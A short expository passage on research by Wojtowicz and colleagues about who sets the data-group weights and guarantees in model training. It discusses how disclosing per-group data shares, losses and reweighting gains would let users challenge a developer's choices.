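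Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the weights and guarantees, and note that whoever sets them gains power over everyone else. At present, the developer usually sets them. Users could at least challenge the developer's choices if they knew each group's share of the data, the model's loss on that group, and how much that loss would fall if the group had more weight. Estimating that reduction requires training extra models, though small ones may be enough where their results carry over to larger ones.
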